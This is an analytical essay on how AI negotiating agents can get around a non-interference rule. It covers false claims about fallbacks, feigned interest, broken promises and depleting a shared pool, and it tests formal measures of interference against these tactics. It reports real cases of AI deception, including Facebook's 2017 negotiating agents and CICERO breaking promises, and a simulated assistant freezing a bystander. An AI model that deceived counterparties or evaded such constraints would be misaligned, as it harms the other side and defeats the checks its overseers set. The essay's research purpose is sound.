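# Gray-zone interference in AI negotiation: deception, selective information, resource depletion and exploited learning

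## Negotiating agents, fallbacks and the non-interference rule

AI agents have begun to bargain with one another on behalf of companies and individuals. They haggle over prices, draw up contracts and, in some settings, divide shared resources. Their designers can forbid them to hack, disable or seize one another, but an agent can still lie about an offer, disclose only convenient facts, exploit a weakness, use up a shared resource before the talks begin, or steer what the other agent learns. These are gray-zone tactics, which worsen another agent's position without breaking the formal rule against interference.

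### Agents that bargain

An AI agent, in the current sense, is a large language model running in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe three steps in the loop. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through the tools it has, observes the result, and starts again. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions, such as placing an order, and turns the results back into text for the model. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop, so it is not an agent. Reid and colleagues use the term "multi-agent system" when two or more agents can affect what each other does or knows, whether through messages or through something like a file that both can write to. They add that words like "plan" and "negotiate" describe patterns of behaviour and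 do not imply human-like understanding or intent. The same caution applies to "lie" and "deceive".

Planned bargaining between such agents is less common than the publicity suggests. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that most agents either did internal work that someone checked or answered customers within tight limits. Few companies had deliberately connected agents to each other. Purchasing is further along. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses negotiating agents from Pactum for small contracts across thousands of suppliers, and as suppliers adopt their own agents, software ends up on both sides of the deal.

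In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), for example, agents running on Claude, the company's language model, traded the real belongings of 69 employees without human intervention once the market had opened. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One seller's agent asked for about $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent pointed to the repairs it needed and offered $55, and they agreed on the seller's agent's counteroffer of $65. In another run of the same market, a weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People whose agents ran on the weaker model generally got worse deals, yet they rated the fairness of those deals almost exactly as the others did (4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair). Nobody had cheated them, but the result shows that a person can come out of a negotiation worse off without knowing it.

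Researchers usually give the talks more structure than an office marketplace has. In the 9,840 negotiations that Liang and Xu ran, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent took turns making formal offers, each stating a quantity and a total payment, and sent a message in ordinary language with each offer. The other side accepted or made a counteroffer, and if ten rounds passed without agreement, both got nothing. The agents agreed in 98.9 percent of cases, after about three rounds on average. A formal offer binds the agent that made it once the other side accepts, but a message can contain anything, including claims the other agent cannot check.

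### Reservation prices, fallbacks and the even split

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, use a bag of rice to explain reservation prices and the bargaining range between them. A buyer can get a kilogram of rice on the open market for $2.00, and a seller can sell it there for $1.00. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each would still rather deal than walk away. At any price between $1.00 and $2.00, both do better trading with each other than on the market, so they disagree only about where in that range to set the price.

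An agent's reservation price depends on its fallback, which is what it gets if no deal is made. Negotiation teachers call the fallback a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", and bargaining theorists call the pair of fallbacks the disagreement point. The buyer refuses to pay $2.10 for rice because the market sells it at $2.00. If the market price rose to $2.50, the buyer would pay $2.10. The reservation price therefore depends on facts outside the talks, and anyone who can change those facts, or the agent's beliefs about them, can change the reservation price.

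*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a negotiation benchmark built on business-school exercises, defines an agent's surplus as what a deal is worth to that agent minus its fallback. The two sides' surpluses add up to the "pie", the value that exists only because they made a deal. In the exercises, each side keeps its fallback private and receives it if they fail to reach agreement.

The standard account of how to divide the pie comes from the mathematician John Nash, who laid down four conditions in 1950. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, sets them out:

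- **Efficiency:** no other available deal would make one side better off without hurting the other.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the units in which one side measures its gains does not change the deal.
- **Symmetry:** if the two sides' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing options that the parties would not have picked leaves their choice as it was.

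Only one rule satisfies all four, namely to pick the deal that maximises the product of the two surpluses. For gains that behave like money, where every unit one side gives up is a unit the other receives, the answer is easy to see without any calculus. The possible deals lie on a straight line, suitable units make the line symmetric, and symmetry and efficiency together then force the midpoint. (The fourth condition does its work only when the line is curved.) Each side gets its fallback plus half of what remains:

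A's payoff = A's fallback + ½ × (total − A's fallback − B's fallback)

One objection to an equal split is that one side may need the money more. Nalebuff once faced this objection from a company 2,000 times the size of Nalebuff's own, which wanted 80 percent of a $5 million saving. It argued that money mattered less to it, so it needed more dollars to gain the same satisfaction. Nalebuff replied that a company that cares so little about money can easily give up 80 percent. The two arguments are equally good. When the possible deals lie on a straight line, Nash's solution avoids the dispute, because equal gains and equal sacrifices both give each side half.

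Suppose two firms each have a purchasing agent, A and B. By combining their orders, the firms can make 100 together. Each can also work alone, using a pool of computing time that both share, and make 20. The fallbacks add up to 40, so a deal creates a surplus of 60. Splitting the surplus equally gives each firm 20 + 30 = 50. The product rule gives the same result, because the firms' gains over their fallbacks multiply to 30 × 30 = 900 at 50/50 but only 40 × 20 = 800 at 60/40. Changing the fallbacks can change the split even when the surplus stays the same. If A's were 40 and B's were zero, the surplus would still be 60, but A would get 70 and B would get 30.

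Real agents depart from the even-split benchmark in various ways. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues told both sides each other's reservation price, five language models came fairly close to it, with sellers averaging between 43 and 50 percent of the surplus. In the game that Liang and Xu used, where the buyer knows more than the seller and delay is costly, the division depended on which company's model was bargaining. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers took 40 percent on average with OpenAI's, 50 with Google's and 70 with Alibaba's. The results in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) fit the theory less well, because its negotiators, which were older and weaker than today's, largely ignored how strong their fallback was. Sellers with poor alternatives still opened at extreme prices, and models conceded more from a strong position than from a weak one. It might be hard to hurt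 such an agent by weakening its fallback, because the agent doesn't take the fallback into account.

There is also a theoretical reason for care. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) objected to the conventional practice of putting any outside option into Nash's formula. On their strategic analysis, an option outside the talks affects the deal only if a bargainer would actually leave to take it, and their experiment with human bargainers favoured that prediction over the conventional one. If A and B could work alone only after ending the talks for good, neither would give up an offer of 50 for a fallback of 20, so lowering the fallback to 10 would change nothing. Nash's formula fits cases where each side keeps receiving its fallback during the talks, so the side with the better fallback can wait more easily. The example is such a case, because both firms keep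 working from the pool until they sign.

### A hard rule beneath the bargaining

So far nothing stops A from breaking into B's systems. To prevent this, a designer can build each agent in two layers. The bottom layer, called the constraint layer, enforces a non-interference rule, a hard limit that forbids an agent to disable, seize or directly alter another agent or anything belonging to it. The top layer holds the bargaining goals, such as getting a good price and closing the deal quickly. The constraint layer first removes the acts that break the rule, and A then picks whichever remaining act serves its firm best.

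A strict ranking differs from a penalty for bad behaviour because the size of the gain makes no difference. Suppose A could cripple B's software, dictate terms and push B down to its fallback. A would then get 80 instead of 50, and a penalty of 25 would not deter it from taking that gain of 30. No designer can be sure that a penalty is high enough for every occasion. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) works out the mathematics for several agents that each rank their goals strictly, using driving as its example. A self-driving car should keep to the speed limit even if it arrives late, and should exceed the limit only to avoid a collision, because avoiding collisions is a hard constraint that comes before every preference.

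*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) argues for the same structure in AI systems generally. A system that optimises hard for a badly specified goal tends to meet its literal terms without achieving what was intended, so some concerns should restrict which outcomes the system may pursue instead of being traded off against other goals. Style and helpfulness can be matters of degree, but privacy, consent, the protection of third parties and non-deception may need to be hard constraints, or nearly hard ones, since a system often has to act on the probability that a constraint applies. The non-interference rule as just stated covers only disabling, seizing and altering, not deception.

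Commercial purchasing agents already operate within something like a constraint layer. Liang and Xu mention rule-based approval, databases for verifying costs and human sign-off, but left these out of their experiments to observe the models on their own. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of negotiations (the strongest never did), which is a fair argument for automatic checks on profit. Such checks protect a firm from its own agent's mistakes, whereas the non-interference rule protects the other side, and B's firm cannot install it in A. The firms have to agree on the rule, or a marketplace has to impose it on both. Reid and colleagues call this federated governance and contrast it with the open internet, where there is no common authority and distrust is the sensible starting point.

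Part of the appeal of such a narrow rule is that it requires no agreement on values. A's firm and B's firm may want different things from the 100, and each may think the other's plans foolish, but both can accept that neither agent touches the other's servers. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, an essay on what bargaining theory leaves out, gives a reason to think such lines are not arbitrary. Critch defines a boundary as a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a fence or a network firewall, and that an observer can identify without relying wholly on the system's own opinion of where the boundary lies.

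The other attraction of the rule is that it protects the fallback. Critch argues that bargaining solutions like Nash's treat the disagreement point as a constant, but what each side gets outside the talks can depend on what happens inside them. Someone who receives an unacceptable threat during a business negotiation may have the other party arrested, whereas after an ordinary failure to agree both would have gone home. Nash himself wrote about this limitation in 1953. Critch concludes that a fallback is meaningful only if it is protected from the negotiation, so the two players need a safe place to walk away to. For many people that place is their home, and norms such as "mind your own business" help keep it safe.

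Identifying a fallback requires knowing which protections exist before the talks start. Critch suggests looking for a physical barrier strong enough to hold, failing that for a social convention that protects the barrier, and failing that for a convention the parties would have agreed to before knowing which side they would be on. In the case of A and B, each firm's own servers and accounts have a barrier around them, and the non-interference rule adds a convention. The pool of computing time has neither. It lies outside both firms and belongs to neither agent, but the fallback of 20 depends on it entirely. A rule that protects only what belongs to B therefore doesn't protect the pool, which B needs in order to be able to say no.

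The rule also protects the starting positions whether or not they are fair. It protects fallbacks of 40 and zero as much as fallbacks of 20 and 20, and a 70/30 division as much as an even one. This is a drawback of staying neutral about values, and a designer who thinks the starting point is unjust will need a further principle to correct it.

Even between equals, A can get around the rule in several ways. It can mislead B by lying about its other offers or by choosing true facts that give a false impression. It can pressure B to concede without giving it a reason to. It can draw down a shared pool of resources before a deal so that B has less to fall back on. If B learns from one negotiation to the next, A can choose its moves to shape what B learns. Any of these can turn a 50/50 split into 60/40 without changing B's code, servers or accounts. Do such acts still count as interference? And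 can a constraint layer detect them, when lies, hard bargaining and ordinary use of a shared pool may look much alike from outside?

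## What counts as interfering with another agent

Software can't enforce the non-interference rule until altering another agent "directly" is defined. The definition must allow offers, even though every offer A makes alters B in some way, since B reads it and changes its plans. Two existing definitions are precise enough to compute. Critch's measures influence that enters an agent without passing through its perceptions. The other, from research on AI assistants, measures how much control an agent has lost over what happens next.

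Two tactics make good tests because each turns the even split into 60/40. In the first, A tells B that it could make 40 on its own, when it could really make only 20. If B believes this, an equal split of the apparent surplus gives A 40 + ½ × (100 − 40 − 20) = 60. In the second, A fills the shared pool of computing time with throwaway jobs before the talks, but tells no lies. This lowers B's fallback from 20 to zero and leaves A's at 20, so A gets 20 + ½ × (100 − 20 − 0) = 60.

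### Influence that bypasses perception

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch divides the state of the whole world at any moment into four parts. For B they would be:

- V (for "viscera"), the agent's inside: B's language model, memory and instructions.
- A, the active boundary, which the inside mainly controls: B's outgoing messages and orders.
- P, the passive boundary, which the surroundings mainly control: incoming messages and B's reading of how full the pool is.
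- E, the environment: everything else, including the other negotiator, its servers and the pool itself.

(The letter A here stands for B's actions, so "agent A" will mean the negotiator wherever the two might be confused.)

Ideally, influence travels inward only through P and outward only through A. The environment can change what B perceives at the next moment, and that perception can then change B's inside, but the environment can't change the inside in one step. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a layer that screens off one set of variables from another. Critch calls a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket", approximate because some influence bypasses P and A in practice, and directed because the inward and outward channels are separate.

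Infiltration measures the inward leak:

Infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Primed letters refer to the next time step and the others to the present. I(X ; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. Infiltration therefore measures how much better an observer who has already seen B's full inner state, actions and perceptions could predict B's next inner state and action by also looking at the outside world. Critch combines the values for all time steps, for example by averaging them or taking the largest. A matching quantity, exfiltration, measures what leaks out of B other than through its actions. Reading B's reservation price from its memory would count as exfiltration, but guessing it from B's offers would not.

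Suppose that on half of all occasions, without warning, agent A breaks into B's server and changes B's record of A's fallback from 20 to 40. An observer who knew everything about B would still have one bit of uncertainty about whether the record would next hold 20 or 40. Observing A's actions as well would remove that uncertainty, so infiltration is one bit.

Agent A could instead send the same false number in a message. The message is part of E while in transit and appears in P at the next step. This step scores zero because V and A have not changed yet and the formula does not count changes to P. Agent B then reads the message. Its next state and action depend on V, A and P, plus any random choices of its own, which are independent of the outside world. An observer who also looked at E would learn that agent A's true fallback is 20, but agent B cannot see this, so it does not affect what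 agent B does next. The observer is therefore equally uncertain about agent B's next state and action with or without E. Infiltration is the difference between those two uncertainties, so it is zero, even though agent B ends up with the same wrong number as after the break-in and signs the same 60/40 deal.

Filling the pool also scores zero for infiltration, because it affects B only through B's perceptions. The pool is in E, and B's usage reading in P shows that it is full, so B lowers its estimate of its own fallback and concedes. If B never checks the reading, nothing inside B changes, although its firm will be poorer if the talks fail. Infiltration would rise if B's own software ran on the pool, because taking the computing time would then slow B's reasoning whatever B perceived.

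These zeros arise because Critch wants to measure whether an agent still makes its own decisions. Critch defines a decision rule as any function that takes V, A and P and returns the next V and A. Since the rule leaves out E, it can describe an agent perfectly only when infiltration is zero. If B is deceived, it still follows its own rule, but on bad information. Critch applies the same reasoning to consent. When two paramecia open their membranes to exchange DNA, the DNA crosses each boundary, but neither paramecium is violated because each opened its membrane according to its own decision rule.

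Mutual information appeals to Critch partly because it means the same thing to everybody, whatever their values. But computing it requires some choices. Scott Garrabrant, another researcher on the foundations of agency, objected that a clean division into actions and perceptions is unrealistic, because both sides or neither may control parts of the boundary. For example, both negotiators may be able to edit a draft contract. Critch replied that one can assign each feature to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among joint contributors.

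Locating an agent's boundary is also difficult. *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that a fixed set of places cannot enclose something whose movements depend on events. A software agent, for example, may well run on whichever server is free. One commenter replied that the variables defining the boundary need not be places, since "skin temperature" follows a person around. The essay's author accepted that the original argument had assumed too much. But such variables may no longer fit a causal model, and Critch's version needs causal directions to distinguish inputs from outputs.

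The result also depends on which histories the observer treats as possible. If agent A broke into B's server every time instead of half the time, the observer could predict the altered record without looking at E, and infiltration would fall to zero. The observer can therefore detect the break-in only by including histories in which A does not break in.

### Seven hard cases

*Agent membranes and formalizing safety*, an online essay from January 2024, suggested that a good part of "safety" might mean keeping AI from piercing such boundaries, and asked for examples of harm that left the boundaries intact. A commenter offered seven. David Dalrymple (davidad), an AI safety researcher who wants to use boundaries in a larger safety plan, answered each one.

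Davidad's test of "piercing" is related to Critch's measure and compares two models of a person. In the first, the outside world affects the person only through the boundary, while in the second, any outside event can affect the inside directly. An act pierces the boundary if it makes the first model's predictions worse relative to the second's.

| Case | Does it pierce the boundary? | Davidad's reason |
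|---|---|---|
| Speaking, which distracts someone | Probably not | Ordinary speech uses the normal flow through the senses. Sound that causes damage, or a stimulus far outside the normal range, would pierce. |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | A safety plan needs separate goals for food, clean water and breathable air. |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help has no counterfactual impact. |
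| Enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside | Probably | The normal model of a person includes being able to walk to nearby streets. |
| Giving someone free food that they would have bought anyway | Probably not | They have the usual control over whether to accept it. |
| Offering a bad trade that someone will accept because of an advertisement they just saw | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency that nobody has corrupted. |
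| Showing them the advertisement oneself | Maybe | It depends on whether the advertisement works as ordinary human influence does. |

Several of these cases are gray-zone tactics in a different form. Destroying food sources resembles filling the pool. The last two cases differ in whether A exploits a weakness B already has or creates one. According to these answers, A may freely exploit an existing weakness and perhaps create a new one.

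The concrete case is harder to reconcile with the rest. It would score zero on Critch's formula because the occupant sees the wall and plans accordingly. Davidad calls it "probably" a violation because his model of a person includes the ability to walk about. If the model also included the ability to buy food, the second case would be a violation too. Similarly, A's throwaway jobs would be a violation if the model of B included the ability to run jobs on the pool. The definition does not specify which abilities belong in the model, so whoever builds the model decides.

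Davidad called advertising a weak point of the whole boundary concept. Extreme and unprecedented stimuli would violate the boundary, but familiar kinds of advertising are already "pretty bad". The concept would need additional criteria against psychological harm, including persuasion by systems far better at it than people. One possibility was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all, with supervising AIs rejecting any action that could carry a message. This would not work for negotiators, who have to exchange messages. The other possibility was a separate criterion for deception, which requires a model of what the listener believes, though davidad noted that treating human mental states as beliefs about the world is not entirely accurate.

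Another participant put more of the burden on the listener, arguing that most people who find someone else's behaviour distracting should become less distractible, because anyone who can declare a boundary wherever they like can use it to extort concessions. The participant made an exception for an air horn in the ear, against which self-defence is not enough. B's equivalent of becoming less distractible would be to disregard any fallback that A cannot document. This would stop the lie about the 40, but it would not protect the pool.

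### Too weak or too wide

A comment on a companion essay, *Protecting agent boundaries*, gave two extreme examples of harm that touches no one's boundary. Someone could starve a town by emptying every supermarket, or kill everybody by blocking out the sun.

One critic in the *Agent membranes* discussion generalized from such cases. The critic argued that a narrow definition of a membrane leaves easily stated ways to torture or destroy an agent without piercing it. Under a wide definition, everyone's membranes overlap and people pierce one another's all the time, so they would have to rely entirely on a theory of implied consent to tell which piercings are acceptable. The critic concluded that no reasonably precise definition could both be useful and come close to guaranteeing safety.

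The example of A and B shows how the wide case goes wrong. If we extend B's membrane to the pool so that A's throwaway jobs count as a violation, equal treatment requires us to extend A's membrane to the pool as well. Every job either agent runs, including the ordinary work the pool is for, then violates the other's membrane.

One defender pointed out that the critic had made a claim about all possible membranes without an argument covering all of them. Another reply was to extend membranes to property, which would cover destroyed food, but someone objected that most people's food sources belong to a farmer. The pool, similarly, belongs to neither agent. Later in the same thread, a participant proposed drawing weighted membranes around friendships, families and companies as well as individuals, but nobody worked out the weights. The thread also contains a conjecture, which helps the critic,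 that a condition on the membrane that ignores what the agent inside wants will probably be either too weak to prevent damage or so strict that it causes damage itself.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue from February 2024, davidad described the aim as formalising injunctions against doing harm and disrespecting autonomy, and agreed that other things, such as clean air, would need specifying separately. Consent was also unresolved. A patient may want a surgeon to cut through the skin to remove a tumour, but an overzealous protector of boundaries would prevent the operation. Davidad hoped that Critch's more ambitious idea of "boundary protocols" would solve this but did not see how to work out the mathematics. A commenter on the dialogue added that some boundaries, such as those of property, have to be chosen, and vary with law and custom.

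Choosing the line would at least help with the pool. The two firms could give each agent half of the computing time and treat any use beyond that as trespass. But the line would then come from an agreement, so an observer could no longer find it just by studying how B works.

In a case contributed by Thomas Cederborg, Bob wants to hurt Steve, whom he knew before anyone built an AI to enforce membranes. An AI uses Bob's memories to create minds that Steve would care about and makes them suffer, without ever telling Steve. It needs no information from inside Steve's membrane and affects nothing there. Designers could close this gap, but Cederborg argued that an AI cleverer than they are would find others, just as it would escape from a box after they had patched the holes they knew about, and that it would be better to build an AI that does not want to hurt Steve.

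Cederborg restricted the argument to clever AIs that already want to hurt someone, and allowed that membranes may be useful elsewhere. But an agent that searches hard enough for a better price may find the gaps in a rule without any ill will. If agents A and B are dividing a fixed 100, for example, A gains whatever B loses in the deal.

### Loss of options

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) introduces "bystander disempowerment" with the example of an AI assistant that runs a manager's calendar. The assistant keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms, so the rest of the team finds it harder and harder to meet. It does not intend this and may not even represent it, since the team's lost flexibility is part of its surroundings. Infiltration would be zero here, because the rooms are in the environment and the colleagues learn about the bookings by looking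 at the calendar.

Yang and colleagues start from empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's own actions determine the future. For B it would be:

Empowerment of B = I(B's next H actions ; the state after H steps | the present state)

H is the horizon, the number of steps to look ahead. Suppose B can run any one of four jobs on the pool and picks each equally often, and each job leaves the world in a different state. An observer who knows B's choice can then predict which of the four outcomes will follow, so B's empowerment is two bits. If A has filled the pool, all four jobs fail and lead to the same state, so B's empowerment is zero.

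Researchers have defined empowerment since 2005 as the largest value this quantity could take, whatever pattern of actions the agent might adopt. Yang and colleagues use "effective" empowerment, which takes the agent's actual pattern of behaviour instead. They add it up over the course of an episode, giving later moments less weight, and call the expected total J. The disempowerment of B by A is then:

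Disempowerment of B = J(B, under A's reference policy) − J(B, under A's actual policy)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the reference policy is the baseline for measuring A's effect on B. If the result is positive, A has disempowered B.

The measure differs from older measures of an AI's side effects, which depend on whether particular states remain reachable. If B can now get computing time only when A chooses to release some, the state in which B's job runs is as reachable as before, but B can no longer bring it about through its own actions, so B's empowerment falls.

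Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about actions by an assistant that raise its user's empowerment and lower a bystander's by at least some fixed amount. If the assistant takes such actions sufficiently more often than the reference policy would, and the resulting losses exceed the bystander's gains elsewhere, the bystander ends up disempowered. The proof mostly consists of adding up losses and gains. For example, ten extra actions that each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.3 bits remove three bits in total, which gains of less than three bits cannot offset.

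Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid to test how often an assistant that helps one agent leaves another worse off. It is a set of simulated worlds, each a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each plan a path to a goal square, earn a point on reaching it, and receive a new goal. An assistant learns by trial and error to help the user. One version maximises the user's empowerment, and the other infers the user's goal and works towards it. Neither version's reward depends on what happens to the bystander. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability and counted those in which the bystander was worse off than with an assistant acting at random.

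| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The range of 27 to 96 percent counts any loss above zero, however small. An assistant whose average effect on the bystander matched that of random movement would still show a loss relative to it in roughly half the layouts by chance. Six of the eight figures lie between 31 and 61 percent, so they are weak evidence that helping one person generally takes options from another. The 96 percent figure is much stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that obscured what the user wanted, and froze the bystander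 to remove it. The other assistant already assumed a randomly moving bystander when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. More ability did not always mean more disempowerment, and the assistant's objective mattered most when its ability was greatest.

The empowerment estimate also departs from the definition. The program tries each of the bystander's possible first moves, then has everyone, including the assistant, act at random for the rest of a three-step horizon. The estimate falls if the assistant has already walled the bystander in with boxes, but not if it is merely ready to close a gap, even though in a negotiation that readiness can be enough to win a concession.

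Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant whose objective gave equal weight to the bystander's empowerment, using 110 further layouts. The ordinary empowerment-maximising assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With equal weighting, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned less. A firm would be unlikely to send an agent to negotiate if the agent gave as much weight to the other side's options as to its own.

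For A and B, this second definition can detect the filled pool, which infiltration does not, but it can't distinguish the lie from a generous honest offer. Suppose B is equally likely to accept or refuse, and each reply leads to a different future, so that B's effective empowerment is one bit. If the lie makes B certain to accept, the measure drops to zero, but an honest offer too good to refuse would have the same effect. On the original definition, which uses the best possible pattern of actions, empowerment stays at one bit in both cases because B could still refuse.

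### The choice of a reference policy

Even for the pool, whether A has interfered depends on what A might have done instead. If A books half the pool for real work, two of B's four jobs no longer fit. B's choice now leads to the first job's outcome a quarter of the time, the second's another quarter, and nothing the remaining half, which comes to 1.5 bits.

- If the reference is an A that is not there, B would have had two bits. A has disempowered B by half a bit.
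- If the reference is an A that acts at random and fills the whole pool half the time, B would have had two bits on half of all occasions and none on the others, an average of one. A has empowered B by half a bit.
- If the reference is an A that keeps to a customary half share, nothing has changed.

The same bookings can therefore be an injury, a favour or neither, depending on the comparison. Yang and colleagues describe their random assistant as a policy of "no assistance", but a random assistant still acts. In one of their layouts the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learns to leave the box alone because freeing the bystander would never help the user. They count this as disempowerment by omission. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, so the bystander is worse off by that comparison. With no assistant, the bystander would have stayed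 in the corner anyway, so the loss is zero. The second comparison gives the same result as davidad's answer about the withheld cure.

A non-interference rule that requires A to leave B no worse off than if A had never existed is too strict for a shared resource, because any use of the pool leaves less for B. Using random behaviour by A as the baseline is too lenient, because an agent that uses computing time at random may waste so much that a fairly greedy one seems considerate by comparison.

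### Counterfactual harm

Neither infiltration nor empowerment takes any account of what B wants. That is an advantage when A does not know B's goals, but it means that both can overlook a bad deal. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the damage to B's interests themselves. They begin with the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an act harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. They then replace "not performed" with a specified default action:

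Harm = the expected value of max(0, B's utility under the default action − B's actual utility)

The expectation is over what would have happened under the default, given what did happen. Calculating it requires B's utility function, a causal model of the situation and a choice of default.

Their medical example shows why outcomes alone are not enough to measure harm. Half of all patients with a certain disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. A second cures 80 percent and kills the rest. Both have a recovery rate of 80 percent. But half of the 20 percent whom the second treatment kills would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is zero. The measure takes the maximum with zero so that the extra cures don't offset these deaths.

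Under this definition, both the lie and the filled pool can count as harm in the negotiation, depending on the default. If the default is that A bargains honestly and leaves the pool alone, B would have had 50 but gets 40, so the harm is 10 in each case. If the default is that A stays away, there is no deal and B makes 20 on its own. Both tactics then count as harmless, and A can say that it has benefited B by 20. The first default also doesn't isolate misconduct, because B would still have lost 10 compared with an even split if A had won its 60 by being patient and arguing well.

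*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) puts a default level of utility into the causal model in place of a default action. Someone would have to decide whether B's default should be 20, 50 or something else. Richens and colleagues recommend choosing the default to suit the case. A drug is naturally compared with a placebo, and a negligent doctor with standard clinical practice. A would be compared with the standard practice of honest negotiators who share a pool. But whoever writes that practice down has to decide which lies, omissions and bookings it allows, and that decision already settles much of what counts as interference.

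## Deceptive offers

A standard of honest negotiation has to define a lie and distinguish it from an honest mistake, a bluff that nobody believes, and a promise that its maker later had good reason to break. Here, a deceptive offer is an offer, claim or promise that an agent makes to cause a false belief about its price, its alternatives, the goods or its intentions.

### A definition based on behaviour

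To deceive, on a common philosophical definition, is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that one does not hold oneself. This is hard to apply to software, because people disagree about whether a language model has beliefs or intentions at all. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, avoid the dispute by using a definition that Ward had worked out with other colleagues. It refers only to what agents do, or would do:

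- An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false.
- An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one course over another. Had the outcome been certain anyway, the agent would have been content with the other course.
- One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it.

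Their example is a game between a fighter, who is strong nine times in ten, and an opponent who wants to attack only a weak one. The opponent sees whether the fighter stands its ground or retreats, but not whether it is strong. Retreating is worth 1 point to a weak fighter, but escaping attack is worth 2, so it stands its ground as a strong one would. The opponent then holds off, as it would if it knew the fighter was strong, so a weak fighter has deceived it.

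The same tests work on agents A and B. When A claims a fallback of 40, B settles for 40 of the 100. B believes the claim, because it would also have settled for 40 after seeing accounts that showed 40, and would have held out for 50 after seeing the true figure of 20. A does not believe it, because A would take 30 if the talks were about to collapse, and an agent that could make 40 alone would refuse. A also chose the false number to get B's agreement, since it would have had no reason to prefer that number to the true one if B had been certain to settle for 40 regardless. An evaluator can apply these tests without looking inside either agent, but must know how each would have behaved in situations that never arose.

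*AI Deception* (2025) gives a looser definition, under which a signal is deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs that change the listener's actions in the speaker's favour, whether or not the speaker intends this. An observer can test for this by watching effects alone. But if a faulty accounting tool always overstated A's fallback, the definition would seem to make A a deceiver. B loses just as much whether the tool is faulty or A is lying, but repairing the tool only solves the first problem.

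### Four lies with the same result

The 60/40 split that A gets by claiming a fallback of 40 looks even to B, because each firm seems to gain 20 over its fallback. In fact A gains 40. Every unit that A adds to its claim brings it half a unit:

A's payoff = 40 + ½ × (the fallback A claims)

If A claimed a fallback of 80, B would get only 20, the same as its own fallback. If A claimed more than 80, B would see no deal worth making and walk away, leaving A with its real fallback of 20. A liar who isn't sure of the other side's fallback therefore has some reason for restraint.

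If both agents lie, the lies may cancel out. Two claims of 40 leave an apparent surplus of 20, and splitting it equally gives 50/50 again. But two claims of 60 add up to more than the 100 available, so both agents conclude that no deal is possible and their firms lose a real surplus of 60. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem showing that when each side's limit is private, no voluntary procedure can guarantee in general that every worthwhile trade takes place.

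A can also reach 60/40 with other lies. Suppose A's firm collects the 100 and pays B's firm its share, and B's firm needs the early delivery slot for the plan to work.

| Kind of lie | What A tells B | The truth | What B thinks it has agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| About its own fallback or price | A could make 40 alone | It could make 20 | Each firm gains 20 over its fallback |
| About the goods | The joint order will bring in 80 | It will bring in 100 | Each firm gets 40 |
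| Feigned interest | Giving up the early slot costs A's firm 20 | A's firm has no use for the slot | A's firm gets 60 but gives up 20, so each nets 40 |
| A promise A does not mean to keep | A's firm will pay back 10 next quarter | It will pay nothing | Each firm ends up with 50 |

Feigned interest is the least obvious of these. A asks for something worthless to it so that it can later "concede" it in exchange for something valuable. Facebook's negotiating agents did this in 2017 (Lewis et al.). *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) cites that work as a case in which an agent learned to deceive by practising against itself, without anyone having designed it to. Meta's CICERO, which played the alliance-making board game Diplomacy against people in 2022, sometimes broke promises to its allies although its makers had tried to keep it honest.

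### Mistakes and broken promises

Suppose A's accounting tool wrongly reports a fallback of 40. A passes the number on, B believes it, and they sign at 60/40. B has lost 10, but A has not deceived B, because A also believed the number and would have turned down an offer of 30.

A lie can also turn out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) cites a Jean-Paul Sartre story in which a prisoner thinks a comrade is hiding with relatives. He tells the guards to look in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition the prisoner has lied, although the guards now know the truth. Comparing an agent's claims with the facts therefore measures its accuracy, which only roughly indicates its honesty.

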